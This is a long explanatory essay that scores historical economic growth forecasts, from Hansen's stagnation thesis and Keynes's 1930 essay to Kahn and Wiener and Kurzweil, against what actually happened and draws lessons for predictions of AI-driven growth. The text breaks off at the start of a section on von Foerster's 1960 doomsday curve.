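# What Past Growth Forecasts Imply for Predictions of AI-Driven Economic Growth

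## What growth forecasts claim and how to score them

A long-run growth forecast predicts how fast an economy's output will rise over a decade or more. Economists, government agencies, engineers and futurists have made such forecasts for about a century, and governments use them to set pension promises, taxes and borrowing. Since 2023 many of the new ones have concerned artificial intelligence, and they disagree unusually widely. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) tabulates fourteen estimates of how much AI will add to yearly growth. The lowest, by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, is 0.07 percentage points, and the highest, from a simulation by the research group Epoch AI, is 30. (Growth that goes from 2 to 3 percent has risen by one percentage point.) Most estimates from banks and international organisations fall between 0.2 and 1.5 points.

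An economy of size 100 that grows by 2 percent a year reaches 122 after ten years. With Acemoglu's addition it reaches 123, and with an extra 30 percentage points of growth a year it reaches about 1,600.

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) attributes the gap to three disputes: which tasks AI can do, how quickly firms and regulators will let it do them, and whether it can automate invention. Evidence on all three is arriving slowly, and argument has not closed the gap so far. In an experiment described in Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), 22 people with opposed views on AI each spent 20 to 80 hours over two months learning to summarise the other side's case to that side's satisfaction, but their forecasts did not converge.

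Old forecasts offer another kind of evidence, because earlier forecasters also faced new technologies of uncertain reach and used many of the same methods, and the outcomes are now known for a good number of their forecasts. Their record can show how far each method tends to miss and in which direction, but not which AI forecast is right, since AI may turn out to be unlike electricity or the computer.

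### What the numbers measure

Real GDP per person is a country's yearly output, adjusted for inflation and divided by its population. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. The two usually move together, but not exactly. *Productivity Growth* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) reports that US labour productivity grew 2.0 percent a year from 2000 to 2024, while real GDP per person grew 1.5 percent. They differ partly because an ageing population works fewer hours per person, and partly because the usual productivity figure leaves out farms, government, nonprofits and households, and so covers about three quarters of GDP. A forecast that was exactly right for one measure would therefore be off by half a percentage point a year if scored against the other.

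Total factor productivity, or TFP, takes more explaining. Economists write output $Y$ as a product of capital $K$ (machines, buildings, software), skilled labour $H$, and a multiplier $T$:

$$Y = T\,K^{\alpha}H^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a number between zero and one, commonly put near one third. In growth rates this becomes

$$g_Y = g_T + \alpha\, g_K + (1-\alpha)\, g_H$$

Statisticians can measure output, capital and labour, but not $T$. In growth accounting, they subtract the other terms from output growth and call what remains TFP growth. Most people read the remainder as technology and better organisation, but it also includes any errors in measuring capital or labour. *The Facts of Economic Growth* (Jones 2015) quotes an older economist who called it the "measure of our ignorance".

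TFP figures from different sources are not always comparable. Better technology raises output, and firms invest some of the extra output in new capital, which raises output again. Some economists credit this second increase to capital and others credit it to TFP, which multiplies the TFP figure by $1/(1-\alpha)$, or about 1.5. This explains most of the gap between two estimates of how much TFP contributed to yearly US productivity growth from 1948 to 1973, which are 3.2 points in Jones's work and 2.1 points in figures the Federal Reserve published in 2017 with a speech by its vice chairman Stanley Fischer. The same factor converts the OECD's forecast of 0.25 to 0.6 points of TFP growth from AI into its forecast of 0.4 to 0.9 points of labour productivity growth. Acemoglu's estimate is 0.07 points a year in Cunningham's table and 0.12 in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*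 (2026), where the quantity is GDP.

Cunningham's top figure needs a similar correction. Epoch AI's model produces total growth of 30 percent a year, and the world economy already grows by about 3 percent, so the added growth is closer to 27 percentage points.

Frontier economies are those with the highest technology and income of their time, and economists usually use the United States to represent them. Countries behind the frontier can copy existing technology, and some in East Asia have at times grown 12 percent a year while doing so. Those episodes are weak precedents for a frontier country, which has nobody to copy.

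### The historical record

American real GDP per person grew about 2 percent a year from 1870 to 2014, rising from around $3,000 to above $50,000 in 2009 dollars. Jones finds that the average depends little on the period chosen, at 1.76 percent for 1870 to 1929 and 2.23 percent for 1929 to 2007. Even the Great Depression, when GDP per person fell by nearly 20 percent in four years, had little effect on the long-run trend, and by 1939 GDP per person was passing its previous peak. Growth has been slower since 2000, at 1.5 percent a year according to the Congressional Research Service, compared with 2.4 percent for 1950 to 1999.

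Before the nineteenth century there was almost no growth. Jones's table for Western Europe and the United States combined shows $590 per person in the year 1, $420 in 1000, $780 in 1500 and $1,240 in 1820, in 1990 dollars. Growth averaged no more than 0.15 percent a year in any of those periods, then rose to 1.24 percent between 1820 and 1900 and 1.94 percent between 1900 and 2006.

The record supports two opposite extrapolations. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, describes a standard story, in which frontier growth stays near its recent 2 percent a year, and an explosive growth story, in which the acceleration of the past 10,000 years resumes and world output eventually grows by more than 30 percent a year. He gives the standard story more weight for the near future, because its data are newer and better, and gives the explosive growth story increasing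 weight over longer horizons.

Labour productivity has been much less steady than GDP per person. The first column of rates below is based on US Bureau of Labor Statistics data for nonfarm businesses. The other two columns come from the Federal Reserve's 2017 figures, whose last two periods are 1996 to 2003 and 2004 to 2016.

| Period | Output per hour, Bureau of Labor Statistics (% a year) | Output per hour, Federal Reserve figures (% a year) | Of which TFP (points) |
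|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1973 | 2.8 | 3.21 | 2.08 |
| 1973–1995 | 1.4 | 1.50 | 0.53 |
| 1995–2004 | 3.1 | 3.25 | 1.80 |
| 2004–2019 | 1.4 | 1.30 | 0.50 |

Labor productivity growth averaged 2.1 percent over the whole span, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business sector labor productivity grew 1.9 percent in 2019*. Most of the variation between periods comes from total factor productivity (TFP), which nobody observes directly. Gordon and Sayed (2024), who use a slightly different sector, estimate growth of 1.1 percent for 2010 to 2019, the slowest decade for productivity growth in recorded US history.

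The two series differ by as much as 0.4 points in a single period. That is larger than several entire AI forecasts, such as Acemoglu's 0.07 or the 0.15 from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a US research group. A small forecast can therefore be right by one series and wrong by the other, so anyone scoring it fairly has to state which series they used.

### Compounding

Growth compounds, so after $n$ years at rate $g$ income is $(1+g)^n$ times its starting level. At 2 percent a year, income doubles in $\ln 2/\ln 1.02$, or 35 years. Doubling in 15 years requires growth of 4.7 percent a year, and a tenfold rise in 15 years requires 16.6 percent.

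In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) use this arithmetic to recommend estimating how much richer people will be in 15 years before working out the growth rate. Most people would find "twice as rich by 2041" a bold claim, yet it requires less than half the growth rate that some AI executives mention in passing.

Compounding also magnifies errors. Suppose a forecaster expects growth of 3 percent a year for 33 years and actual growth is 2 percent. Forecast income ends at 2.65 times its starting level and actual income at 1.92 times, so the forecast level is 38 percent too high. Wladawsky-Berger (2026), reporting on a survey of economists, writes that growth of 3.5 percent instead of 2.5 leaves the US economy about 25 percent larger by 2050. A change in growth of this size has already happened. US business productivity grew by 3.22 percent a year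 from 1995 to 2004 and by 1.33 percent from 2004 to 2015, and *What Explains the Post-2004 U.S. Productivity Slowdown?* (2017) estimates that business output in 2015 was about $2.9 trillion lower than it would have been at the earlier pace.

### Scoring a forecast

A forecast needs a quantity, a place, a number and a date before anyone can score it. Moll and Imas have bet that US real GDP per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033, which should be easy to check in 2034. The World Economic Forum's 2018 article *Why economists and scientists disagree on long-term growth* is harder to score. It found it plausible to expect "a significant pickup in productivity growth over the next five years" but gave no number, so almost any rise could count as a success.

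When a forecast gives a number, its error is the forecast growth rate minus the actual rate, in percentage points per year. A positive error means the forecast was too high. Errors in the final level grow with the horizon, as the 33-year example shows, so they make a ten-year forecast look better than a fifty-year one even when both missed the growth rate by the same amount. Measuring error in points per year makes the two comparable, though the error in the level still matters to some users, such as pension funds.

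A forecast's error is also hard to judge without a benchmark. The usual one is the no-change forecast, which predicts that growth will continue at its long-run average. It takes no skill, so a method that cannot beat it has added nothing. The table shows a rough test with productivity data at the three dates when the trend broke. It compares the no-change forecast (the average from 1947 up to each date) with a common alternative, which assumes growth will continue at the rate of the most recent period.

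| Forecast date | No-change forecast | Latest period carried forward | What followed | Error of each (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.4 (to 1995) | +1.4 and +1.4 |
| 1995 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 3.1 (to 2004) | −1.0 and −1.7 |
| 2004 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 1.4 (to 2019) | +0.9 and +1.7 |

Carrying the recent period forward did no better at the first date and clearly worse at the other two. But the no-change forecast was itself off by about a point or more each time. These are hard dates for it, since economists picked them afterwards precisely because growth changed there, and a forecaster at the time would also have had earlier, unrevised data. For GDP per person it has done better. Someone in 1929 who projected the 1.76 percent of the previous six decades would have been half a point too low through 2007. (That half point, over 78 years, still left actual income about 43 percent above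 the forecast.)

The yardstick's worst failure came earlier. A forecaster in 1820 who relied on the preceding three centuries would have predicted growth of 0.15 percent a year and seen 1.24 percent by 1900. The yardstick fails when the growth process itself changes, and the boldest AI forecasts predict such a change. Its good record since 1870 is still evidence against them, but weaker evidence than it would be against a forecast of ordinary growth at a slightly different rate.

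Many forecasts are conditional, so scoring them means checking whether the condition held and, if it did, whether the number was right. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, projects US growth of 15 percent a year by 2030 in a scenario where AI does almost half of today's cognitive work. If AI does only a tenth of that work in 2030, the 15 percent figure will be untested. Model results that their builders do not believe are also conditional. Ege Erdil, the lead author of Epoch AI's model, has said that he does not predict 30 percent growth over the next ten years.

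Conditions can also keep a forecast from ever being proven wrong. Goldman Sachs estimates that AI will add about 1.5 percentage points to yearly US productivity growth over the ten years after widespread adoption, but the ten years have no start date until someone defines "widespread". An untested forecast should not count as a success. An unmet condition should not always count against the forecaster either, because a warning sometimes prompts the policy that averts the outcome.

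Some forecasters give a prediction interval, a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. A single outcome is weak evidence of how good such a range is, but over many forecasts, about nine in ten outcomes should fall inside the 90 percent intervals. If only six in ten do, the forecasters were overconfident.

### Why famous failures are not an error rate

People remember forecasts that failed spectacularly and forget dull ones that were right. An economist who predicted in 1950 that American income per person would grow by about 2 percent a year would have been close, since it grew by 2.16 percent a year to 2007. We therefore can't use a collection of notorious misses to estimate how often forecasts miss. If five forecasts in a hundred go badly wrong and a book reprints only those five, the failure rate in the book is 100 percent, while the actual rate is 5 percent.

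The bias can serve either side, since sceptics of AI can collect broken promises of abundance and enthusiasts can collect economists who declared growth finished just before a boom. The World Economic Forum article says that neither economists nor scientists have a great record on long-term predictions, which may well be true, but it gives no count to support this. Measuring the record requires a complete set of forecasts, chosen before anyone looks at the outcomes. Official bodies that publish projections on a fixed schedule come closest to providing one, and measured error rates come from their archives.

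Selection also affects current forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys of AI experts may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field, and that answers vary substantially with the wording of the question. Published estimates are also subject to selection, since a paper that finds no effect of AI on growth is less newsworthy.

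Even a complete archive of forecasts contains less evidence than its size suggests, because many forecasts can be wrong for the same reason. When US productivity growth slowed after 1973, every forecast that had assumed the earlier pace turned out too high, so a hundred such errors are closer to one observation than to a hundred. Long-horizon tests are limited in the same way, because the years since 1870 contain only about five non-overlapping 30-year periods, and each gives one observation of the frontier economy.

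## Predictions argued from the conditions of the day, 1930 to 2001

Many long-run growth forecasts have come from one person or a group of colleagues reasoning about the economy of their day. They identify the forces that seem to drive or limit growth, judge which will last, and sometimes attach a number. Many claims about AI and growth are still made this way. The older forecasts include those of some of the best-known pessimists and optimists of the twentieth century, and enough time has passed to compare nearly all of them with what happened.

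### Hansen's stagnation thesis

In December 1938 the Harvard economist Alvin Hansen gave the presidential address of the American Economic Association, printed as *Economic Progress and Declining Population Growth* (1939). The United States had been in depression for most of a decade, and the latest recovery had stalled well short of full employment. Hansen started from the premise, which he thought most economists accepted, that unless someone invests about as much as households save, total spending falls short and people lose their jobs. He argued that American firms were running out of things to invest in.

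He gave three reasons. First, the frontier had closed, leaving no new territory to fill with towns and railways, and he expected foreign investment to matter far less than it had in the nineteenth century. Second, population growth was slowing. The country had added 16 million people in the 1920s and was adding about half as many in the 1930s, and the best forecasts he had suggested about a third of the 1920s figure for the 1940s. More people need more houses, power lines and factories, and he roughly estimated that population growth had accounted for 60 percent of American capital formation in the late nineteenth century. Third, new technology no longer required as much capital as the railway and the car had. Both industries were maturing, many newer inventions saved capital, and in the 1930s "nothing has emerged" on the same scale. He called the result secular stagnation, a lasting condition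 of "sick recoveries which die in their infancy" and persistent unemployment.

The secular stagnation thesis is hard to score because it concerned jobs more than output. Hansen gave no growth rate, and he thought income per person could keep rising as fast as before with half the usual investment. Fogel (2005), in *Reconsidering Expectations of Economic Growth After World War II*, writes that stagnationists were really arguing about whether the country would need high government spending to prevent permanent mass unemployment. O'Rourke likewise describes secular stagnation as at least as much a policy prescription as a prediction.

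Some parts of Hansen's argument can be checked, though. The 1950 census counted about 19 million more Americans than the 1940 census, while Hansen's sources had implied an increase of about 5 million. Unemployment fell below 3 percent by 1953. Terborgh argued as early as 1945 that rates of population growth predicted spurts of economic growth poorly, as Marginal Revolution's *George Terborgh’s The Bogey of Economic Maturity* (2014) recounts. The one good reply from Hansen's defenders is that federal spending took a much larger share of output after 1945 than in the 1930s, mostly because of defence, so the peacetime economy with small government that he worried about never occurred.

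His view of technology has proved least accurate. *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century* (Field 2003) measures TFP growth between years near economic peaks, so that the slump doesn't distort the comparison. In private business outside farming, TFP grew 2.3 percent a year from 1929 to 1941, faster than in the boom of 1919 to 1929 (2.0 percent) or the period from 1941 to 1948 that included the war (1.3 percent). Manufacturers employed 10,918 research workers in 1933 and 27,777 in 1940. Chemists developed nylon and Teflon, TFP growth in electric utilities more than doubled, and governments built roads that later made trucking and suburban housing more productive.

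These figures depend on the end year. John Kendrick, whose data Field used, had compared 1929 with 1937 and found TFP growing more slowly than in the 1920s, but 14.3 percent of the labour force was still out of work in 1937. Field's end year, 1941, is better but not perfect, since unemployment was still 9.9 percent. The economist Robert Gordon later adjusted the capital figures for buildings and machines that firms kept in service longer than usual, and found slightly faster TFP growth in 1950 to 1964 (1.13 percent a year) than in 1928 to 1950 (1.05 percent). Field disputes the adjustment because old machines probably also worked less well, but invention had not stopped by either estimate.

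Hansen took weak investment as evidence of weak invention, but in the 1930s invention continued even though investment was low. Railways, for example, raised their productivity by 2.9 percent a year while their capital stock shrank after 1931. Hansen was partly right that new techniques were not absorbing savings, but he badly underestimated how much they would raise output once demand recovered.

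Economists kept writing about secular stagnation after the conditions that prompted the idea had passed. Fogel counted 10 journal articles on it from 1938 to 1940, 65 in the 1940s and 59 in the 1950s, by which time western Europe was growing at about twice the usual long-run rate. The economist Lawrence Summers revived the term in November 2013, after another weak recovery (Backhouse and Boianovsky 2015). American unemployment fell below 4 percent within the next five years.

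### The slump that economists expected after the war

Hansen's thesis shaped what many economists expected after the war. *Postwar Economic Problems* (Harris, 1943) collected essays by Hansen, his former student Paul Samuelson and others. In a passage that Econlib reproduces, Samuelson wrote that if the war ended within six months and the government demobilised in haste, dropped price controls and cut its deficits, the country would face "the greatest period of unemployment and industrial dislocation which any economy has ever faced". *Unemployment Ahead*, a wartime article in The New Republic, argued that the car, aircraft, shipbuilding and electronics industries together could not keep even a third of their wartime jobs.

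There was reason for alarm, as Fogel puts the number of soldiers and defence workers about to lose their positions at around 21 million, in a labour market of about 60 million. The war lasted two years longer than in Samuelson's scenario, but the government did then demobilise fast, and most price controls were gone by the end of 1946. A 37-month expansion followed the eight-month recession of 1945, and by 1953 civilian employment was 15 percent above its wartime peak.

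Forecasters in the late 1940s kept predicting a slump after earlier predictions of one had failed. Zarnowitz (1992), in *An Analysis of Annual and Multiperiod Quarterly Aggregate Forecasts*, describes a small, reputable group whose average prediction for 1947 was a 6 percent fall in gross national product (GNP, a close relative of GDP). GNP rose by about 11 percent. The group then predicted a slight fall for 1948, and GNP rose again at about the same rate. In December 1949 a larger panel predicted a 3.5 percent fall for 1950. GNP rose by more than 10 percent, partly because of the Korean War, which began in June 1950.

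These were forecasts of GNP in current dollars, so inflation accounts for much of the error. Official accounts now show that real GDP fell by about 12 percent in 1946, as war production stopped, and by about 1 percent in 1947. The pessimists were right that output would drop but wrong about jobs and spending, which were what they had warned about.

Zarnowitz traces the failure to estimates that used data and relationships from the 1930s, and to false analogies with the years after the First World War. Households in 1946 had wartime savings and had gone years without new cars, so their 1930s spending habits were a poor guide. One-year forecasts became much more accurate once economists had postwar data. Between 1953 and 1976, their average error was less than half the error from assuming that next year's change would equal this year's.

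At least one economist, W. S. Woytinsky of the Social Security Board, correctly predicted "very little unemployment". He reasoned that many women would leave war jobs for home and many veterans would go to college while munitions orders wound down. In his memoir, *Stormy Passage*, he blames the slump forecasts on intellectual fashion and the idea that the American economy had matured. He also writes that some economists had set out to frighten Congress into action and ended up frightening themselves. He is not a neutral witness, since his own forecast came true, but his explanation of where the workers would go holds up well.

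The warnings may have helped prevent the slump. Fear that veterans would be jobless helped pass the GI Bill of 1944, which paid for many of them to study. But Congress never enacted the large peacetime spending programme that the stagnationists thought necessary, and unemployment stayed low anyway.

### Growth abroad that few expected

Fogel's review also covers the rest of the world, and most of the forecasts in it were too low. His table of total GDP shows that the American economy grew about fivefold between 1950 and 1999, while Hong Kong's grew 28-fold, South Korea's 39-fold and Taiwan's 47-fold. The three Asian economies grew 7 to 8 percent a year over that period. Into the 1970s, many economists thought the rise in East Asian incomes was a fluke that could not last.

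These predictions often rested on culture or population. The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal argued in 1968 that India would struggle to sustain high growth because its culture favoured asceticism. The oceanographer Roger Revelle told the American Academy's Commission on the Year 2000 in the 1960s that people in India would probably be somewhat worse off in 35 years (Daedalus, *Toward the Year 2000*, 1967). Calories per person in India instead rose by 20 percent between 1961 and 2000, and total GDP rose about eightfold between 1950 and 1999.

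Demographers had a theory that birth rates fall about 20 years after death rates do. By 1973 this had not happened in poor countries, and leading demographers began to abandon the theory, about a year after *The Limits to Growth* warned that population would outrun the planet's capacity. Fertility then fell quickly. In China it went from 4.8 children per woman in 1970 to 1.7 in 2003. The theory was right about the decline but wrong about its timing, and an error in timing can't be distinguished from a wrong theory until the predicted change happens.

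Fogel ends with a story from Simon Kuznets, one of the founders of national income statistics. Kuznets used to tell his students that economists in 1850 thought the progress of the previous decade was too great to continue, and that economists around 1900 said the same of the previous half century. He thought science fiction writers came closer, but were still too pessimistic. Without names or numbers, the story can't show how common the economists' view was. It is right that such predictions were too pessimistic for the frontier economies, where growth per person was faster in the twentieth century than in the nineteenth.

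Fogel's abstract calls the postwar forecasts "uniformly too pessimistic". His own text lists exceptions, however, and so do the optimists of the same decades.

### Keynes on income and on hours

John Maynard Keynes first gave "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren" as a lecture in 1928 and published it in 1930, as the Depression deepened. He thought people were mistaking the pains of rapid change for decline. He reasoned that capital growing by 2 percent a year would increase more than sevenfold in a century, and that technical efficiency was improving as well. He concluded that living standards in the advanced countries would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years, and that people might then work fifteen hours a week.

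Keynes's income forecast has done very well. A rise of four to eight times in a century means growth of 1.4 to 2.1 percent a year. American real GDP per person grew 2.23 percent a year from 1929 to 2007, to about 5.6 times its 1929 level. If growth from 2007 to 2030 averages between 1 and 1.5 percent a year, it will reach 7 to 8 times that level, near the top of his range. Britain is also within the range, but lower. The forecast has done well even though Keynes wrongly assumed there would be no important wars and no important increase in population.

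His range also lies close to the no-change forecast, since the average American growth rate up to 1929, continued for a century, gives a 5.7-fold rise. Keynes's achievement was to trust the long-run average when few others did.

Keynes's forecast of working hours was far too low. Employees on American private payrolls work about 34 hours a week on average, more than twice what he expected. He thought that people's basic needs were limited and that people would choose leisure once those needs were met. People did take some of the gain from higher productivity as shorter weeks, longer holidays and retirement, but they took most of it as goods and services.

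Shorter hours also make Keynes's income forecast harder to reach. A full-time week in 1930 was roughly 45 hours, so a fifteen-hour week would have cut labour by two thirds. For income to rise four to eight times as well, output per hour would have had to rise 12 to 24 times, or 2.5 to 3.2 percent a year for a century. American labour productivity has grown about 2.1 percent a year since 1947. If Americans now cut their week to 15 hours and produced as much per hour, their income would be a little over three times the 1930 level, which is below his range.

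### Kahn and Wiener's year 2000

Herman Kahn made his name as a nuclear strategist before he turned to forecasting at the Hudson Institute, which he co-founded. In 1967 he and Anthony Wiener published their projections in *Daedalus* and in a longer book. Their main scenario, which they called "surprise-free," assumed that established trends would continue and left out wars, depressions and stagnation. They added that it would be very surprising if 33 years passed without surprises.

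They projected that American GNP per person, $3,560 in 1965, could be anywhere from under $5,000 to over $15,000 by 2000 in 1965 dollars, or growth of 1 to 4 percent a year. The range was so wide that the outcome was likely to fall within it. Their best estimate was bolder. It assumed moderate population growth and put total GNP close to the top of a range from under $1,500 billion to nearly $4,000 billion. If "close to the top" means about $3,500 billion, their population figure of 320 million gives roughly $10,900 per person, or growth of 3.3 percent a year.

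Actual growth was slower. At the Congressional Research Service's average of 2.4 percent a year for 1950 to 1999, $3,560 would have grown to about $8,200 by 2000. At the 2.16 percent that Jones reports for 1950 to 2007, it would have grown to about $7,500. By these figures, the best estimate was between a third and a half too high, an error of about one percentage point a year. The no-change forecast of 2 percent would have been closer, at $7,100.

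Kahn and Wiener were confident because the postwar boom had convinced them that governments now knew how to keep economies stable and growing. Without that, they wrote, "we would not now take such a sanguine view of future economic prospects". They also repeated Keynes's mistake about leisure by expecting richer societies to care less about work and efficiency.

They predicted East Asian growth much better than most economists of the time. They thought that Chinese-influenced economies outside China could sustain growth of about 8 percent, close to what Taiwan, South Korea and Singapore achieved. But they listed 10 percent growth in China among the surprises that their scenario ruled out, and China grew at about that rate for three decades from around 1980.

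### Countries that were about to overtake America

Fogel describes how economists in the 1960s and 1970s made a game of guessing when Soviet income per person would pass America's. Most guesses fell within the next quarter century. In the 1980s the game started again with Japan.

The calculation needs only the income gap and two growth rates. If the leader has income $Y_L$ and grows at rate $g_L$, and the follower has $Y_F$ and grows at $g_F$, the paths cross after

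$$t = \frac{\ln(Y_L/Y_F)}{\ln\big((1+g_F)/(1+g_L)\big)}$$

years. Take a follower with half the leader's income that grows at 5 percent while the leader grows at 2. They meet in 24 years. If the follower grows at 3 percent, they meet in 71 years, and if its growth falls to 2 percent they never do. The answer depends almost entirely on how long fast growth lasts.

These forecasts failed because a country that is catching up has less left to copy as it nears the frontier. Fogel says the Soviet forecasts wrongly assumed that the Soviet Union had the faster long-term growth rate. Japan's income per person did rise tenfold in four decades, but its growth slowed sharply after 1990. At market exchange rates, Japanese income per person exceeded the American level for some years around that time, but it never did after adjustment for Japan's higher prices.

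### Kurzweil and the growth rate that would double

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made his growth forecast at the end of another boom. In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he argued that technology improves exponentially and that the rate of improvement itself rises. He thought economists were projecting in straight lines because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight. He cited American labour productivity, which had grown 1.6 percent a year until 1994, then 2.4 percent, and then at a 5.3 percent pace in one quarter of 2000.

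He concluded from this that the economy could safely grow faster than 3.5 percent a year, which he described as the Federal Reserve's speed limit. He also concluded that the underlying growth rate would keep doubling about every decade, which implies a rise from 3.5 percent in 2001 to 7 percent in 2011 and 14 percent in 2021. He wrote in a section heading that the growth of the 1990s "Was Not a Bubble", and said that share prices should triple once investors understood his argument. He expected recessions to be shallow and short.

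FAI's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026) checked the growth claim. From 2002 to 2024, annual growth in American real GDP exceeded 3.5 percent only in 2004 and in 2021, when the economy was rebounding from the pandemic. The recession that began in 2007 was the deepest since the 1930s. Kurzweil wrote only that the economy was capable of passing 3.5 percent, not that it would do so every year. He did not qualify the doubling claim in this way.

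The economist Arnold Kling suggested in an early undated essay that people might not absorb new technology fast enough to keep demand for it growing, which he called adoption drag. On Econlib (2005) he proposed a test: if output per person in 2025 was more than five times its 2005 level, growth would have outpaced the national debt and the cost of pensions. Passing would have required growth of 8.4 percent a year. FAI puts output per person in 2025 at about 1.6 times its 2005 level, up from $44,000 to $70,000. Even that looks too high, since the Congressional Research Service's figure of 1.5 percent a year implies about 1.35 times.

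In a 2024 book, Kurzweil conceded that measured productivity growth had slowed since the 1990s, which he explains by arguing that GDP leaves out the value of free digital services. He estimates that American social media users get more than $1 trillion of value a year from services that added about $36 billion in advertising revenue to GDP. That valuation is contestable, but even if it is right, adding the missing $1 trillion to 2019 US GDP of about $21 trillion would raise output by 5 percent. Spread over the years since 2002, that is less than 0.3 points of growth a year. Adding $3 trillion instead would raise growth by about 0.8 points a year. Kurzweil's doubling rule predicted growth of about 12 percent by then.

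### Did forecasters simply project the recent past?

One possible explanation for these predictions is that forecasters expect the mood and growth of the previous decade to continue. The table shows what each had just seen.

| Forecast | Recent experience | Expected | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keynes, 1930 | Weak British growth in the 1920s, then a slump | Income up 4 to 8 times in a century | On course for 7 to 8 times in the US |
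| Hansen, 1938 | A decade of depression | Weak recoveries, lasting unemployment | Unemployment under 3 percent by 1953 |
| Slump forecast for 1947 | Depression, then a war boom | Dollar GNP down 6 percent | Up about 11 percent |
| Kahn and Wiener, 1967 | Two decades of boom | About 3.3 percent a year per person | 2.2 to 2.4 percent |
| Soviet and Japanese overtaking, 1960s to 1980s | Fast catch-up growth | Fast growth continues | Growth slowed |
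| Doubts about East Asia, to the 1970s | Fast catch-up growth | Growth fades | 7 to 8 percent a year for decades |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | Productivity boom | Growth rate doubles each decade | Growth slowed |

Hansen, writing at the bottom of a depression, and Kahn and Wiener, writing near the top of a boom, fit the pattern well, since they took the conditions around them as the new normal. Kurzweil and the overtaking forecasts fit too. The 1947 group fits only loosely, because they set aside the huge wartime expansion they had just lived through as abnormal and went back to the decade before it.

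Keynes does not fit this pattern, because he looked past both the slump and Britain's poor decade to the trend of earlier generations. The doubters about East Asia and the economists in Kuznets's story saw fast growth and wrongly expected it to stop. These cases rule out a simple correction such as "assume the opposite of whatever people have just experienced", which would have worked in 1938 and 2001 but failed for South Korea.

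A better rule is to ask whether the country is at the frontier. In the frontier cases here (Keynes, Hansen, Kahn and Wiener, Kurzweil), the long-run average of about 2 percent would have predicted annual growth in income per person to within about half a percentage point. For countries behind the frontier, neither a recent trend nor a long average was much use, because growth depended on how much catching up was left and whether the country's institutions would allow it.

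Fogel himself is a mild example of the pattern. He gave his paper in 2004, near the end of the productivity boom, and guessed that economists meeting again in 2024 would be struck by how pessimistic they had been. But American productivity growth slowed. He also forecast that China would buy 45 million cars a year by 2025, and after the country's car output rose by more than a third in one year, he suspected that his forecast was too low. Chinese sales in the mid-2020s were closer to 30 million vehicles a year. His forecast that growth per person in the leading Western economies would not exceed 2 percent a year has held up.

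### When the technology arrives and the growth does not

Kahn and Wiener also listed one hundred innovations that they thought would almost certainly appear by 2000. Richard Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) reports that eight experts later rated each forecast on a five-point scale. A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was "good" or better, and fewer than half met that standard. About 80 percent of the computing and communications forecasts did, but no other field exceeded 50 percent. The accurate forecasts included pervasive business use of computers and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. Human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining were among the lowest rated.

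Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, puts the overall score at about 45 percent and argues that Kahn and Wiener had expected 90 to 95 percent. He infers this from a second list in their book, of "less likely" innovations, to which they gave odds of up to about 83 percent. Their odds for the main list must have been higher. He admits that many items were vague and that nobody asked other experts at the time, so it is hard to know how difficult the predictions were.

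The computing forecasts came true while productivity growth was slow. Business computers spread during the slow years from 1973 to 1995, and smartphones and social media arrived after the boom that followed had ended in 2004. Kurzweil, too, correctly predicted that computing would keep getting cheaper at an exponential rate, but his growth forecast was far off. FAI notes that he still expects artificial general intelligence (AI able to match people at any intellectual task) roughly when he said it would come, a date that looks far more reasonable now than it did in 2005.

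How much this should worry someone who predicts GDP growth from AI capability depends on why the growth failed to appear. There are at least two plausible explanations.

One explanation is that better computers are not enough for faster growth. Firms have to reorganise around a new technology, customers have to want more of what it produces, and work that computers can't do limits how much total output can rise. Some of the benefit may also never show up in GDP. FAI discusses research suggesting that better video games reduced the hours that young men chose to work, in which case the technology made people happier but lowered measured output. If this is the main explanation, it applies to AI as well, and we could infer little about growth from a correct forecast of what AI will be able to do.

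The other explanation is that computing was the exception. Most of Kahn and Wiener's predictions outside it failed, including new kinds of transport and deep control over the body and the weather. They may have expected 3.3 percent growth because they expected rapid progress in nearly every field, but that progress came only in computing. AI optimists can then argue that AI, unlike earlier computers, could speed up research in the lagging fields too. The record of the 1967 predictions does not refute this argument, but the argument adds a claim that needs its own evidence, such as faster progress in energy, medicine, construction and transport.

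Field thinks that inventions from the Depression years supplied much of the productivity growth of the 1950s and 1960s, after years of having little visible effect on output. A technology could therefore take ten or twenty years to affect growth, so a few years of ordinary GDP figures would not show that AI has failed economically. The possibility of such a delay also counts against forecasts of a very quick effect.

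Several AI forecasts of that kind have not yet reached their deadlines. FAI quotes Elon Musk's prediction that double-digit growth was 12 to 18 months away, which means around mid-2027, and that triple-digit growth was possible within about five years. It also quotes an OpenAI employee who writes as Roon and expects growth above 5 percent in 2027. To see what would count as evidence that AI had changed the growth trend, FAI fitted a simple statistical model to quarterly US growth since late 2020. A single quarter at a 10 percent annual rate would fall outside the model's 99 percent prediction interval and would be hard to explain without either AI or a rebound from some disaster. A quarter at 5 percent would fall inside the interval, so Roon's forecast could come true without being evidence of a change in trend.

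## Curves fitted to centuries of population and output

Forecasters who reason from their own decade tend to overrate its importance. Some researchers have tried to avoid this by fitting a single curve to thousands of years of data and extending it forward. The best-known attempt is *Doomsday* (Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), a paper in *Science* whose full title gave Friday, 13 November 2026 as the date on which world population would approach infinity.

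### A date for infinity

Heinz von Foerster was a physicist at the University of Illinois who studied self-regulating systems. He and his two co-authors collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted this formula to them:

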